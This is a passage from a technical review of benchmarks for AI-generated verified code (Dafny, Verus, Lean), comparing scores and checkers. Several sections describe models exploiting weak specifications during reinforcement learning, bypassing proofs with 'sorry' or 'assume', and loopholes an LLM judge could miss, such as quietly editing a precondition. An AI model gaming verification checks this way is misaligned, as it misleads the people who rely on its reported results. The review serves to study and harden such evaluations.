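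A single test would have exposed the problem. The file for LC0033 gives [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123] as the expected result for a nine-element list, but only in a comment, which Lean does not run.

### Finding weak specifications before testing models

Automatic testing can find many such defects. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a check that generates values to look for a second output that satisfies a postcondition for the same input. For LC0033, [] and [3, 5] would be two such outputs. This check and two others, which test whether the conditions fit the benchmark's own test cases, found defects in 18 of CLEVER's 161 specifications without using a language model. The same method found defects in 13 of VERINA's 189 specifications in nine minutes, and an automated prover helped raise that total to 16.

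The developers of both benchmarks accepted nearly all of these findings. VERINA's team has dealt with 15 of the 16, but CLEVER's had not released its fixes when the paper appeared. Corrections to the original benchmarks do not automatically reach the copies and translations in Bursuc and colleagues' collection. The tests miss a great deal, since Sosso and colleagues' audit found 80 arguably wrong references in CLEVER.

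*DafnyCert* (2026) calls a specification weak if two programs both verify against it but return different outputs for the same valid input. Anyone can confirm the weakness by checking both programs with `dafny verify` and then running both on that input with `dafny run`, without trusting the tool that found them. The definition also covers specifications that deliberately allow several answers, such as one for a search method that may return any position where x occurs, so a person still has to decide which cases are mistakes.

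Weak specifications matter even more when models are trained on them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Tan, one of the benchmark's thirteen authors, trained open models on Dafny tasks derived from APPS. His system assembled the model's output into complete programs and rewarded the ones that verified. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but further analysis showed that the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions.

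After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks, a new round of training in which the models could also respond to error messages raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two results are not directly comparable because the tasks and the training method both changed, but they show that a rising success rate can be misleading even when the model never changes the specification. The models in the 2025 benchmark did not train on its pass-or-fail results during the tests, so they had less opportunity to learn which tasks can be passed through a loophole.

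### Restoring hints compared with writing the program

Bursuc and colleagues tested the same models on DafnyBench material in two formats. In one, the models restored the missing hints in the original files, and in the other, they wrote the program and its proof from the specification.

| Model | Restoring hints | Writing code from the specification | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89.2% | 67.0% | 22.2 points |
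| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.2% | 61.2% | 24.0 points |
| Grok Code | 82.1% | 52.8% | 29.3 points |
| GLM-4.5 | 81.6% | 20.3% | 61.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.3% | 58.2% | 17.1 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 73.8% | 30.2% | 43.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 72.0% | 63.9% | 8.1 points |

Every model did worse when it had to write the program. But the two tests differ in several other ways, so the format may not account for the whole gap.

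| | Restoring hints | Writing code from the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 782 complete files, or a random subset for four of the models | 443 tasks with one method each |
| Code given to the model | The program and its lemmas | None, and no lemmas |
| Attempts | 10, plus retries for long answers | 5 |
| Check | DafnyBench's original metric | Fixed template and a search for bypasses |

The number of attempts probably explains little, because Loughridge and colleagues found in 2024 that success rates levelled off after about five. The missing lemmas may matter more. In DafnyBench, a model can use any lemma the original author proved. Bursuc and colleagues removed the lemmas along with the code, so a model that needs one has to discover and prove it itself.

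Other differences make the specification-to-code tasks easier. Bursuc and colleagues split long files into separate methods, which shortens each task, and the model can choose whichever algorithm is easiest to prove correct. On the other hand, 26.9% of DafnyBench's files need no hints. Some of the 443 tasks are presumably just as simple, but the model must still write a program for each of them.

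The largest and smallest gaps both look unusual. GLM-4.5 solved 42.0% of all Dafny tasks from specifications and 67.4% of those from VerifiedCogen, so its 20.3% here is low even for this model, and something other than the format may have lowered it. GPT-5's gap is small partly because the limit on answer length reduced its score for restoring hints.

DafnyBench's original metric does not protect the executable code, so some of the 89.2% may come from altered programs, and the true gap may be smaller than 22 points. The template prevents this in the specification-to-code test, which provides no program to alter, but it also makes the result depend entirely on the specification. For example, returning −2 from DafnyBench's binary search breaks the instructions of a hint-completion task, but it would be a legitimate solution if the same method were set as a specification-to-code task.

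To isolate the effect of the format, an experiment could give models the same 443 methods in both formats, with the original lemmas, the same number of attempts and the same checker. For the hint-completion version, the harness could keep the code fixed and mark gaps for invariants and assertions, although the model would then see where the hints belong.

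## AlgoVeri: a second filter after the verifier

A fixed template stops a model from changing the specification, but most specifications describe only the result, not the method. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires particular textbook algorithms, so a proof alone doesn't show that a model has done the task. After the verifier accepts a program, a language model therefore judges whether the program implements the required algorithm. This judge is also supposed to catch cheating.

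### The same 77 tasks in three languages

AlgoVeri has 77 specification-to-code tasks, each in Dafny, Verus and Lean. They cover data structures, sorting, graph algorithms, dynamic programming and some mathematics, such as Gaussian elimination. Many require a proof about a whole structure. For example, proving that one rotation preserves the order of the elements in a red-black tree, a self-balancing search tree, is fairly easy, but a proof for insertion must also show that every path from the root to a leaf still has the same number of black nodes.

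Specialists in formal methods wrote the specifications by hand and gave them the same meaning in each language. One task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For [3, 1, 2] the answer is 2, from the elements 1 and 2. The specifications in all three languages require that some increasing subsequence has the returned length and that none is longer. In the 2025 vericoding benchmark, by contrast, the Dafny and Verus versions of this task accept any result between 0 and the length of the list, while the Lean version requires the true maximum.

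Because the tasks are matched, a gap between languages reflects the language, its verifier and the models' experience with both, rather than easier questions in one language. Some differences remain, since list elements are 32-bit integers in Verus but unbounded in the other two languages. Zhao and colleagues also concede that the shared definitions are sometimes unnatural in Lean, which makes its proofs harder.

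At least one specification differs slightly between the Dafny and Lean versions. The maximum-flow task asks how much can flow through a network from a source s to a target t when each connection has a limited capacity. The preconditions are meant to exclude two connections from one node to the same neighbor. The Dafny version compares positions in a node's list of connections, so it excludes every duplicate. The Lean version, as printed, only requires that two connections to the same neighbor be equal, so it allows identical copies.

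Suppose s has one connection of capacity 5 to a node a, and a has two identical connections of capacity 5 to t. Lean's definition counts the flow out of a once per connection, so a flow of f from a to t counts as 2f. This must equal the flow from s to a. Flows are whole numbers, so the flow from s to a must be even, and its maximum is 4. A standard algorithm would return 5, so it could not be proved correct for this input. Zhao and colleagues ran formal checks on some of the hardest specifications, including this one, but they tested whether each clause was satisfiable and necessary, which would not expose a mismatch between languages. The effect on the scores is small, because one task is worth 1.3 percentage points.

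### The two stages

The model receives a description in ordinary language and a file with the specification, and returns the whole file with the program and proof filled in. If the verifier rejects it, the model gets the error messages and tries again, in most cases for up to 15 rounds. Once the verifier accepts, the judge receives the description and the answer, writes an analysis and concludes with YES or NO. AlgoVeri reports the share of tasks that pass the verifier and the share that pass both the verifier and the judge.

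Sorting shows why the first stage may not be enough. A typical specification in Dafny is:

```dafny
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

The first postcondition requires the result to be sorted, and the second requires it to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Only one list meets both conditions for a given input, so the specification is not weak. But bubble sort and merge sort both satisfy it, and Zhao and colleagues use this example to explain why they added the judge. To sort a million numbers, bubble sort needs up to about 500 billion comparisons, while merge sort needs about 20 million.

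### Success rates before and after the judge

Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks verified, the percentage left after the judge's check, and, in brackets, the share of verified tasks the judge removed.

| Model | Runs × rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 × 8 | 49.4 → 42.9 (13%) | 14.3 → 11.7 (18%) | 23.4 → 11.7 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 × 15 | 55.8 → 40.3 (28%) | 26.0 → 24.7 (5%) | 9.1 → 7.8 (14%) |
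| GPT-5 mini | 1 × 15 | 41.6 → 30.5 (27%) | 7.8 → 6.5 (17%) | 5.2 → 5.2 (0%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 × 15 | 21.0 → 13.5 (36%) | 7.7 → 7.0 (8%) | 12.6 → 7.0 (44%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 × 15 | 44.2 → 28.6 (35%) | 13.0 → 10.4 (20%) | 26.0 → 14.3 (45%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 × 15 | 25.3 → 18.3 (28%) | 9.5 → 9.1 (4%) | 3.8 → 3.8 (0%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 × 15 | 32.5 → 29.9 (8%) | 13.0 → 13.0 (0%) | 6.5 → 6.5 (0%) |
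| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1 × 15 | 23.8 → 17.3 (27%) | 7.7 → 6.5 (15%) | 3.6 → 3.5 (4%) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10 × 15 | 35.1 → 33.8 (4%) | 11.7 → 10.4 (11%) | 5.2 → 5.2 (0%) |
| Devstral 2 | 1 × 15 | 9.1 → 6.1 (33%) | 8.1 → 7.3 (10%) | 3.5 → 3.4 (4%) |
| Devstral 2 | 10 × 15 | 33.8 → 18.2 (46%) | 14.3 → 13.0 (9%) | 6.5 → 6.5 (0%) |

In a single run, the judge removed 13% to 36% of the verified Dafny programs and 4% to 18% of the Verus ones. In Lean the share ranged from nothing to half. Several of these percentages rest on very few programs. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 43 tasks to 31 in Dafny, but only from 7 to 6 in Lean. (GPT-5 mini's exact figure of 30.47% in Dafny doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 77, so it may be a misprint.)

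The judge also changes some rankings. Before its review, Gemini 3 Flash leads GPT-5.3 Codex in Dafny by 43 tasks to 38. Afterwards, Codex leads by 33 to 31, even though it had about half as many rounds. Codex also has 18 verified tasks in Lean and 11 in Verus, but only 9 in each language pass the judge. The comparison between languages, which was the reason for matching the specifications, therefore depends partly on the judge.

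The rows for ten runs presumably count a task as solved if any run succeeds. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the judge rejected 27% of the verified Dafny programs in an average run, but across ten runs it eliminated only one of the 27 verified tasks. The model may have written the requested algorithm in some runs and a simpler one in others, or the judge may have judged similar programs differently. As with union scores, more answers per task mean more chances for a bad one to pass. If the judge wrongly accepted one bad program in 20, independently each time, a task with ten bad but verified programs would have a 40% chance of passing.

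### What the judge removed

Zhao and colleagues describe two kinds of failure in the outputs. The first is cheating, where a model bypasses the proof with `sorry` or by assuming a contradiction. The second, which they call algorithmic degeneracy, is a verified program that implements a simpler version of the requested algorithm.

AlgoVeri gives union-find without path compression as its example of degeneracy. Union-find tracks which items belong to the same group. Each item points to another, and following the pointers leads to the group's representative. If 1 points to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, finding the representative of 1 takes three steps. Path compression then makes 1 and 2 point directly to 4, so the next search from either takes one step. Both versions return 4, so a specification that covers only the returned value cannot distinguish them.

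According to the paper's results table, the judge also filters out trivial programs. A trivial program that satisfies the reference specification is a sign that the specification is weak, as with the empty-list solution to LC0033. Other reasons for rejection in the judge's prompt include empty function bodies and calls to existing functions that already do the work. The rule against such calls may matter most in Lean, whose libraries include sorting functions with finished proofs.

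Of the reasons for rejection, only trusted constructs let a program pass the verifier without a proof. Programs rejected for other reasons do satisfy the specification in the file. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many programs were rejected for each reason, so the percentages in the table don't show how often programs passed without a proof. Anywhere from none to all of Gemini's 12 rejected Dafny programs might contain an `assume`.

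### The rules and their enforcement

The prompts tell the model not to bypass the compiler and name some forbidden constructs as examples:

| Language | Constructs named in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume`, `verify false`, `axiom`, `extern`, `expect` |
| Verus | `assume`, `admit`, `#[verifier::]` |
| Lean | `sorry`, `admit`, `axiom`, `constant`, `partial`, `unsafe`, `@[extern`, `@[implemented_by` |

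These lists fill several gaps in the 2025 vericoding prompts, for example by naming `expect` in Dafny and `implemented_by` in Lean. The Verus entry covers `external_body`, but read literally, it also bans harmless attributes, such as one that gives the solver more time. The lists still omit Dafny lemmas without a body and Lean's `native_decide`.

The prompts also forbid changes to the given definitions, the function signature and the specification, but the model returns the whole file, so it can change them. The paper does not describe an automatic search for forbidden constructs or a comparison of the returned specification with the original, although the published evaluation code may contain both. Enforcement as the paper describes it therefore depends on the judge.

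The judge is poorly equipped to detect an edited specification because its prompt contains only the description and the model's answer, not the original file. For example, the Dafny version of maximum flow has a precondition, `capacities_bounded`, that limits the network to 1,000 nodes. If a model changed `|g| <= 1000` to `|g| <= 1`, the network could have at most one node. Another precondition requires s and t to be different nodes, so no input would be valid and the proof would be vacuous. The judge would have to spot the altered number in a long list of definitions, whereas a comparison with the original file would reveal it immediately.

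A mechanical check can handle this kind of cheating in Lean. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a proving system that freezes the file up to the end of the theorem statement, so only the proof can change. The system accepts a proof only if Lean Comparator, a separate checking tool, finds that the file compiles without `sorry` and uses only permitted axioms. Under these rules, it proved either the theorem or its negation for each of the 189 VERINA tasks.

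AlgoVeri would need some changes before it could use the same method. In its Lean files, the model's helper code comes before the definition of the postcondition, so a new declaration there could change what a symbol such as `<` means in that definition. Comparing the compiled theorem with the original would reveal such a change. Some task files also contain `sorry` in place of simple termination proofs, and the prompt includes an instruction to leave those alone. As with the BigNum tasks, a strict axiom check would reject even honest proofs that rely on the affected definitions, so the benchmark's developers would first have to complete the termination proofs.

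### How reliable is the judge?

The paper doesn't name the judge model, compare its verdicts with human judgments, or report an error rate. It describes only one verdict per program, whereas AlphaVerus sampled 32 when it compared specifications. VeriBench did test its judge, though on a different task, and found only moderate agreement with people.

The judge's prompt could cause errors. The judge is instructed to reject answers that use `sorry`, but the prompt doesn't mention that AlgoVeri put `sorry` in some of the Lean files. A judge that followed the instruction literally would reject honest solutions to the tasks with those files. This might explain some of the large losses in Lean for GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-OSS-120B, but the paper doesn't include the verdicts needed to check.

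The filter can lower the final rate by rejecting a valid solution, or raise it by missing an `assume` or an edited specification. The true share of valid solutions could therefore be lower than the rate after filtering.

There are few enough programs to check the judge by hand. Across the three languages, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Flash produced 137 verified programs, and the judge removed 30 of them. People could read all 137 and record separately whether each one contains a trusted construct, changes the specification or uses a different algorithm. Reading only the 30 removed programs would reveal wrong rejections but not missed cheating. The developers could also test the judge on programs with known faults, such as a correct merge sort with one postcondition removed.

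### Should a correct program fail for using another algorithm?

Someone who needs a verified sorting function may not care which algorithm it uses. The reference specification was supposed to define success, and a verified program meets it. The rule can even reject a faster program. One AlgoVeri task asks for a linear search through a sorted list to find where a number belongs. A binary search can satisfy the same specification and is much faster on long lists, but under the judge's instructions it should fail if the description asks for a linear search.

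But AlgoVeri is meant to measure whether models can verify algorithms that require difficult reasoning, and an easier algorithm can remove the difficulty. The maximum-flow task requires Edmonds-Karp, which repeatedly finds a path that can carry more flow. To prove it correct, a model must show that once no such path remains, the current flow is the largest possible. A program could instead try every whole-number flow within the capacities and return the largest value. Its proof would need to show little more than that the program had tried them all, but the program would be too slow for all but the smallest networks. Without the judge, AlgoVeri would count this program the same as a verified Edmonds-Karp.

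Zhao and colleagues answer the concern about the judge by calling it a sanity check and stating that formal verification remains "the primary judgment". This is true in that the judge can't pass a program that the verifier rejects, and readers can ignore the second stage because the paper reports both rates. But the headline results depend on the judge. The abstract gives Gemini 3 Flash's scores after filtering, which are 40.3%, 24.7% and 7.8%, and the paper describes the first as "full correctness". The rate at which Gemini satisfied the Dafny verifier, 55.8%, is in the results table but not in the abstract.

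A benchmark can measure speed directly. *VeriContest* (2026), a collection of competitive-programming tasks in Verus, submits its own reference programs to an online judge, which runs them on tests with time and memory limits. It also reviews specifications to remove unnecessary constraints on the implementation. If time limits were applied to models' answers, they would reject the exhaustive search for maximum flow but allow a binary search in place of a linear one. They would be less useful for enforcing a particular variant, such as path compression, when the simpler version is fast enough to pass the tests.

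Another option is to give the model the program and ask only for the proof. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with AlgoVeri's 77 Lean specifications, using programs written by GPT-5.2, as it had for CLEVER. Its eight-billion-parameter model proved 62.3% of the programs correct, far above any Lean score in the table, but it didn't have to write the code. It also couldn't switch to an easier algorithm to simplify a proof, although GPT-5.2 could have chosen one when it wrote the programs.

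## VerifyThisBench and Verus-SpecGym: when the model writes the specification

AlgoVeri supplies a formal specification with every task, but people who want a program usually start with a description in ordinary language. When a benchmark does the same and the model writes the specification too, a ban on edits has nothing to compare the answer with. Suppose the task is to return the position of a largest element in an array. Verus accepts this answer:

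```rust
fn max(a: &[i32]) -> (result: usize)
    requires a.len() > 0,
    ensures result < a.len(),
{
    0
}
```

The program always returns the first position. The postcondition only requires the result to be a position inside the array, so the proof is complete and uses no trusted construct. A faithful specification would also require `a[result]` to be at least as large as every other element. A denylist, an axiom report and a comparison of syntax trees would all miss the problem, because the fault is in the specification the model wrote.

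### VerifyThisBench: competition problems in seven tools

The array task comes from VerifyThis, an annual competition in which people have 90 minutes to specify, write and verify a program. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) collects 41 challenges from 2011 to 2024 and divides them into 154 tasks. Models attempt each task in seven tools: Dafny, Verus, Why3, Frama-C, VeriFast, VerCors and CBMC. The last four check programs in established languages such as C and Java.

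A model gets five attempts at each task with each tool. After each failure, it sees the tool's error messages and its own earlier attempts. It works through the tasks in a challenge in order, and its last answer to each task goes into the prompt for the next.

An answer passes if the tool reports no errors within one minute. Deng and colleagues state no rule against `assume` or other trusted constructs, and they describe no search for them. The criterion also does not require an answer to address the task, so a model could return its verified answer to the previous task unchanged and pass again.

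Despite this freedom, the best of the nine models, o3-mini, passed only 3.6% on the first attempt and 9.4% after five. Most failures were compilation errors, so the models often failed before the content of their specifications mattered. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

### Asking the model whether its specification fits

Deng and colleagues asked each model whether its own passing answers solve the intended problem, and they call the share of "yes" answers coherence. The table shows the five models with the highest pass rates after five attempts. The last column is the product of the other two.

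| Model | Passed the tool | Of these, judged to fit the task | Passed and judged to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 9.4% | 82.0% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.0% | 45.3% | 3.6% |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 36.5% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.9% | 34.2% | 2.3% |

The share judged to fit averaged 43% across all nine models. Deng and colleagues read some of the passing answers and found most models' verdicts on them honest, with o3-mini's as the exception. They do not report how many answers they read or how often o3-mini's verdicts were wrong. If the other models' negative verdicts are right, most of those models' passing answers prove something other than what the task required.

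CBMC and Verus had the highest average pass rates, 18.1% and 8.2%, which Deng and colleagues attribute to their similarity to C and Rust. Weak specifications may also explain part of the advantage. Llama's percentages correspond to 58 passes in these two tools, but Llama judged only two of those to fit. GPT-4o passed 20 tasks in Verus and judged that none fitted. CBMC checks a C program's assertions and some built-in safety conditions, so a program with no assertions gives it little to check.

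### Supplying part of the answer

VerifyThisBenchXS is an easier version with 481 tasks, made from people's past solutions. In 195 tasks, the model receives the specification and must write the program and proof. In 196, it receives the program and proof and must write the specification. In the remaining 90, it must supply missing invariants and other hints. Some tasks already include part of what the model must write.

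With help, the best score after five attempts rose from 9.4% to 16.0% (DeepSeek V3). On the five tools that appear in both versions, o3-mini's score also rose, from 3.8% to 6.4%. Its overall score fell from 9.4% to 6.4% because the easier version leaves out CBMC and Verus, for which no past solutions existed. Those two tools had accounted for 72 of o3-mini's 101 passes.

Even that comparison is rough, because more than half of the easier tasks use Why3. In Dafny alone, the nine models' average rose from 4.5% to 21.5%, and Claude's score rose from 11.0% to 41.9%. In VerCors, which has only 26 of the easier tasks, the average fell from 5.3% to 1.3%.

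Models had the highest average pass rate when the specification was missing, at 9.5%, compared with 9.3% when the program was missing and 6.3% when hints were missing. Deng and colleagues conclude that models are best at working out what a given program is supposed to do. However, a missing specification is the easiest gap to fill with something trivial, such as `requires false`, and the pass rate alone doesn't show whether a model did this or understood the program.

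### Verus-SpecGym: testing the specification by running it

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests only the specification, not the program or proof. Its 581 tasks come from the programming contest website Codeforces. An agent receives a problem statement and a Verus file with fixed data types, and fills in two functions. `pre_spec` decides whether an input is valid, and `post_spec` decides whether an output is correct for that input.

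The evaluator then tries both functions on concrete cases. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the four kinds with a search for the leftmost position of k in a sorted array, where −1 means k does not occur.

| Test | Example | Required verdict | Average number per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20 | `pre_spec` accepts | 80 |
| Invalid input | [3, 2, 3], k = 2 | `pre_spec` rejects | 21 |
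| Correct output | −1 for the first array with k = 24 | `post_spec` accepts | 78 |
| Wrong output | 3 for the first array with k = 20 | `post_spec` rejects | 55 |

In the last row, position 3 contains 20, but the leftmost 20 is at position 1. A specification that requires only that the output be a position of k would accept this output and fail the test. A task counts as failed if the specification gives even one wrong verdict.

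Official contest tests supply only valid inputs and correct outputs. Most of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs come from "hacks", in which one competitor submits an input designed to break another's program. If the website rejects the input as invalid, it becomes a test for `pre_spec`. If the input is valid and the attacked program gives a wrong answer, that answer becomes a test for `post_spec`.

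Specifications are logical statements, and Rust cannot normally run them. For each case, the evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it. If Verus can prove neither, the evaluator translates the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it. For example, "for all i below n" becomes a loop over those values. The verdicts from running this code depend on the translation, which nobody has proved correct.

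The agent's prompt fixes the data types and the test code but does not mention `assume` or `admit`. An agent could try to put an assumption in one of the optional proof helpers that lets Verus prove a contradiction. Under the procedure in the paper, the evaluator tries to prove acceptance first, so the specification would appear to accept every output and would fail the tests with wrong outputs. The prompt describes a different procedure, in which Verus has to prove only the expected verdict for each test, so a contradiction available in every test would let the specification pass them all. Agarwal and colleagues report no such attempt.

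### A parity check in place of a common divisor

Codeforces problem 1051B gives the whole numbers from l to r, where r − l is odd. The program must divide them into pairs so that the two numbers in each pair have no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a postcondition that checks the range, the number of pairs and that no number appears twice. For the divisors, it wrote this:

```rust
p.a % 2 != 0 || p.b % 2 != 0
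```

This requires at least one of the two numbers to be odd. The condition is necessary, because two even numbers share the divisor 2, but it doesn't rule out shared odd divisors greater than 1. For the numbers 3 to 6, one of the hacks contains the output (3, 6), (4, 5). The specification accepts the pair (3, 6) because 3 is odd, although both numbers are divisible by 3.

A simple wrong program satisfies this specification on every input. It pairs the smallest number with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on. Each pair adds up to l + r, which is odd because r − l is odd, so each pair contains exactly one odd number. A model could prove that this program meets the specification without any trusted construct. The right solution is just as short. It pairs consecutive numbers, as in (3, 4) and (5, 6), because they never share a divisor above 1.

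A specification can let wrong programs through if its precondition excludes valid inputs or its postcondition accepts wrong outputs. Other errors are less dangerous because they may make a correct program impossible to verify but cannot help a wrong one pass. The statement of problem 1028C guarantees that all but at most one of the given rectangles share a point, but GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both left this out of the precondition. A program would then have to work for inputs that never occur. Gemini's postcondition for problem 2074D errs in the same direction by rejecting correct answers.

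Benchmarks use different names for these errors. Agarwal and colleagues call a precondition sound if it rejects all invalid inputs, whereas VERINA calls it sound if it accepts all valid ones.

### Scores, and what a model judge misses

Each agent had $2.50 and 75 minutes per task. It could test its draft on three sample cases, all of them valid inputs or correct outputs.

| Model | All tests passed | Passed if only valid inputs and correct outputs count |
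|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The difference between the columns shows why a benchmark needs cases that the specification should reject. Without them, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored almost 19 points higher. Many of the open models' failures were specifications that did not compile, so their low scores partly reflect unfamiliarity with Verus. The cost limit may also have lowered the scores of the more expensive models.

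Misunderstanding the problem does not explain most of GPT-5.3 Codex's errors. Agarwal and colleagues had Python programs by the model for 187 of the problems it had specified incorrectly, and 153 of those programs (82%) passed the contest tests. The set of tasks the model solved also varied from run to run. It solved 56% to 58% of the tasks in each of three runs, but 35% in all three and 76% in at least one.

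A benchmark without such tests might use a language model to judge the specifications, as AlgoVeri does for algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues measured how well this works by having GPT-5.3 Codex judge the 527 of its own specifications that compiled. For each one, they gave the model the problem, a few test cases and the specification.

| | Tests accept | Tests reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 310 | 49 |
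| Judge rejects | 26 | 142 |

The judge accepted 49 of the 191 specifications that failed a test, or 26%. About one in seven of the specifications it accepted was wrong. These errors would be hard to see in the overall success rate, which would be 61.8% of all tasks by the judge's verdicts instead of 57.8%. The difference is small because the judge also rejected 26 specifications that passed the tests, which offsets about half of its misses. Some of those 26 rejections may be correct, since a specification can pass every test and still be wrong.

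The 26% applies to one model judging its own work, and a different judge might do better. But the tests can only undercount errors. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a few dozen tests of each kind catch nearly all the failures that the full set catches. That result helps save time, but it cannot reveal errors the full set misses.

### Which scores are comparable

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, test both specification writing and verification with VeriCodeBench, a set of 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model writes a specification and must then verify its program against it. A separate check compares the specification with a hidden list of requirements. Each required precondition must imply what the model wrote, so that the model cannot exclude valid inputs. The model's postconditions must imply the required ones. Success requires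 both a verified program and full coverage of the list.

Qian and colleagues say that this check rejects passes obtained with a vacuous specification. But the printed formula leaves a gap because the check can use any subset of the model's conditions. If the hidden precondition for the array task is `a.len() > 0`, a model could write that condition and add `requires false`. The first condition would satisfy the check on its own, while `requires false` would make any program verify. Requiring the hidden preconditions to imply all of the model's preconditions would close the gap, and the matching code may already require this.

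*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) also describes evaluating specifications as the bottleneck, and it uses a formal equivalence score instead of comparing specifications with a reference.

| Benchmark | The model writes | A success requires |
|---|---|---|
| VerifyThisBench | Specification, program and proof | No errors from the tool |
| Verus-SpecGym | Specification | The right verdict on every test |
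| VeriCodeBench | Specification, program and proof | A verified program and coverage of the hidden requirements |

A VerifyThisBench pass rate is not comparable with a score on a fixed specification, because the model chose what to prove. It is at best an upper limit on the share of tasks solved. The 77.8% on Verus-SpecGym does not measure proofs, so its closest counterpart is VERINA's separate specification score, which Ye and colleagues report as 52.3% for o3. These two scores still differ in the language, the problems and the age of the models, and o3 had a single attempt without tools. CLEVER is stricter than both because it requires a proof of equivalence.

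Multiplying a specification score by a proof score does not give an end-to-end rate either, because, as Qian and colleagues point out, the two steps depend on each other. A more complete specification can be harder to prove, and one that leaves out a requirement can be easier. Their design allows a cleaner comparison, in which the same model attempts the same tasks once with its own specification and once with the reference. If success in both cases means a verified program that meets the hidden requirements, the difference in success rates measures how much the model loses by writing the specification itself.

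## How many reported successes may be invalid

For most of these benchmarks, nobody has published the share of successes that are invalid. The evidence suggests about 3% for one set of DafnyBench answers. For the 2025 vericoding benchmark, it supports only an upper limit, which is 2.4% under favorable assumptions and about 14% for Dafny under less favorable ones.

### Scoring the same answers twice

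Running a stricter checker on the saved answers would directly measure the share of reported successes that are invalid. Nobody appears to have published such a re-scoring for the 2024 DafnyBench results, the 2025 re-run or the vericoding results.

The closest substitute for a direct measurement comes from SEVerA figures that Wizwand reports second-hand. In them, a baseline on DafnyBench loses about 2.9% of its successes when the code must stay unchanged. AlgoVeri's two rates can't be used to calculate the share of invalid passes, because its judge also rejects proofs that exploit no loophole but verify the wrong algorithm.

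Sosso and colleagues ran new agents on CLEVER and did not re-score the original answers. (CLEVER's original test produced one end-to-end success, which leaves little to re-score.) Their results do show that flawed references affect the two kinds of proof very differently. Just under a third of each agent's verified programs had a flawed reference, but the share is far smaller among the equivalence proofs:

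| Agent | Specifications proved equivalent, in any run | Of these, with a flawed reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 | 2 (3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 2 (3%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46 | 2 (4%) |

A specification that is faithful to the problem description is usually not equivalent to a flawed reference specification, so the equivalence proof fails and the flaw rarely produces a success. A program, however, only has to satisfy the reference, which is easier when the reference is too weak. Passes gained this way are valid under CLEVER's rules, but a score based only on program proofs overstates how many programs do what their descriptions require.

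Breen and colleagues apply stricter rules to LCB-Pro-Dafny, a set of competitive-programming tasks, than to DafnyBench. On DafnyBench they keep the original success conditions, which don't stop an answer from changing the given definitions. On LCB-Pro-Dafny, an answer fails if it changes the specification, a given definition or a given function, or if it uses shortcuts such as `assume` or `{:extern}`. They also compile the LCB-Pro-Dafny programs to Python and run them on the original contest tests, which can expose a program that exploits a weak specification. Rechecking their 725 accepted DafnyBench answers under the stricter rules would show how many still pass, provided the checker ignored assumptions already in the task files.

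### Which answers are available

Re-scoring requires the answers, the checker's code and the right version of the verifier. A legitimate proof can fail under a different version. For instance, Ye and colleagues set VERINA to Lean 4.18.0 by default and offer 4.24.0 for proofs that use `grind`, an automated tactic. A proof written with `grind` for the later version could fail under the default and be wrongly counted as invalid.

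| Work | Verifier version | Material that the paper or README describes as released |
|---|---|---|
| Loughridge and colleagues | Dafny 4.3.0, used to select the programs | Tasks, scraped programs and evaluation code |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Dafny 4.11.0, Verus 2025.08.25, Lean 4.23.0-rc2 | Tasks, pass-or-fail results, inspection reports and scripts |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Dafny 4.11.0 | None mentioned |
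| Ye and colleagues | Lean 4.18.0 or 4.24.0 | Tasks and evaluation code |
| Sosso and colleagues | Lean 4, with their own copy of CLEVER's repository | Solution files, results for each task, prompts and code |

Of these five, only Sosso and colleagues mention releasing the files their agents produced. The README for the vericoding benchmark lists the outcomes of 55,397 runs and the reports on the inspected successes, but not the generated programs. The repositories may contain files not listed in their descriptions.

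Banerjee and colleagues must have kept many of their models' attempts, because they built a training set of about 31,000 examples from them. Those attempts could show how often the diff-checker rejected a program that would have verified. The DafnyPro paper doesn't report that number.

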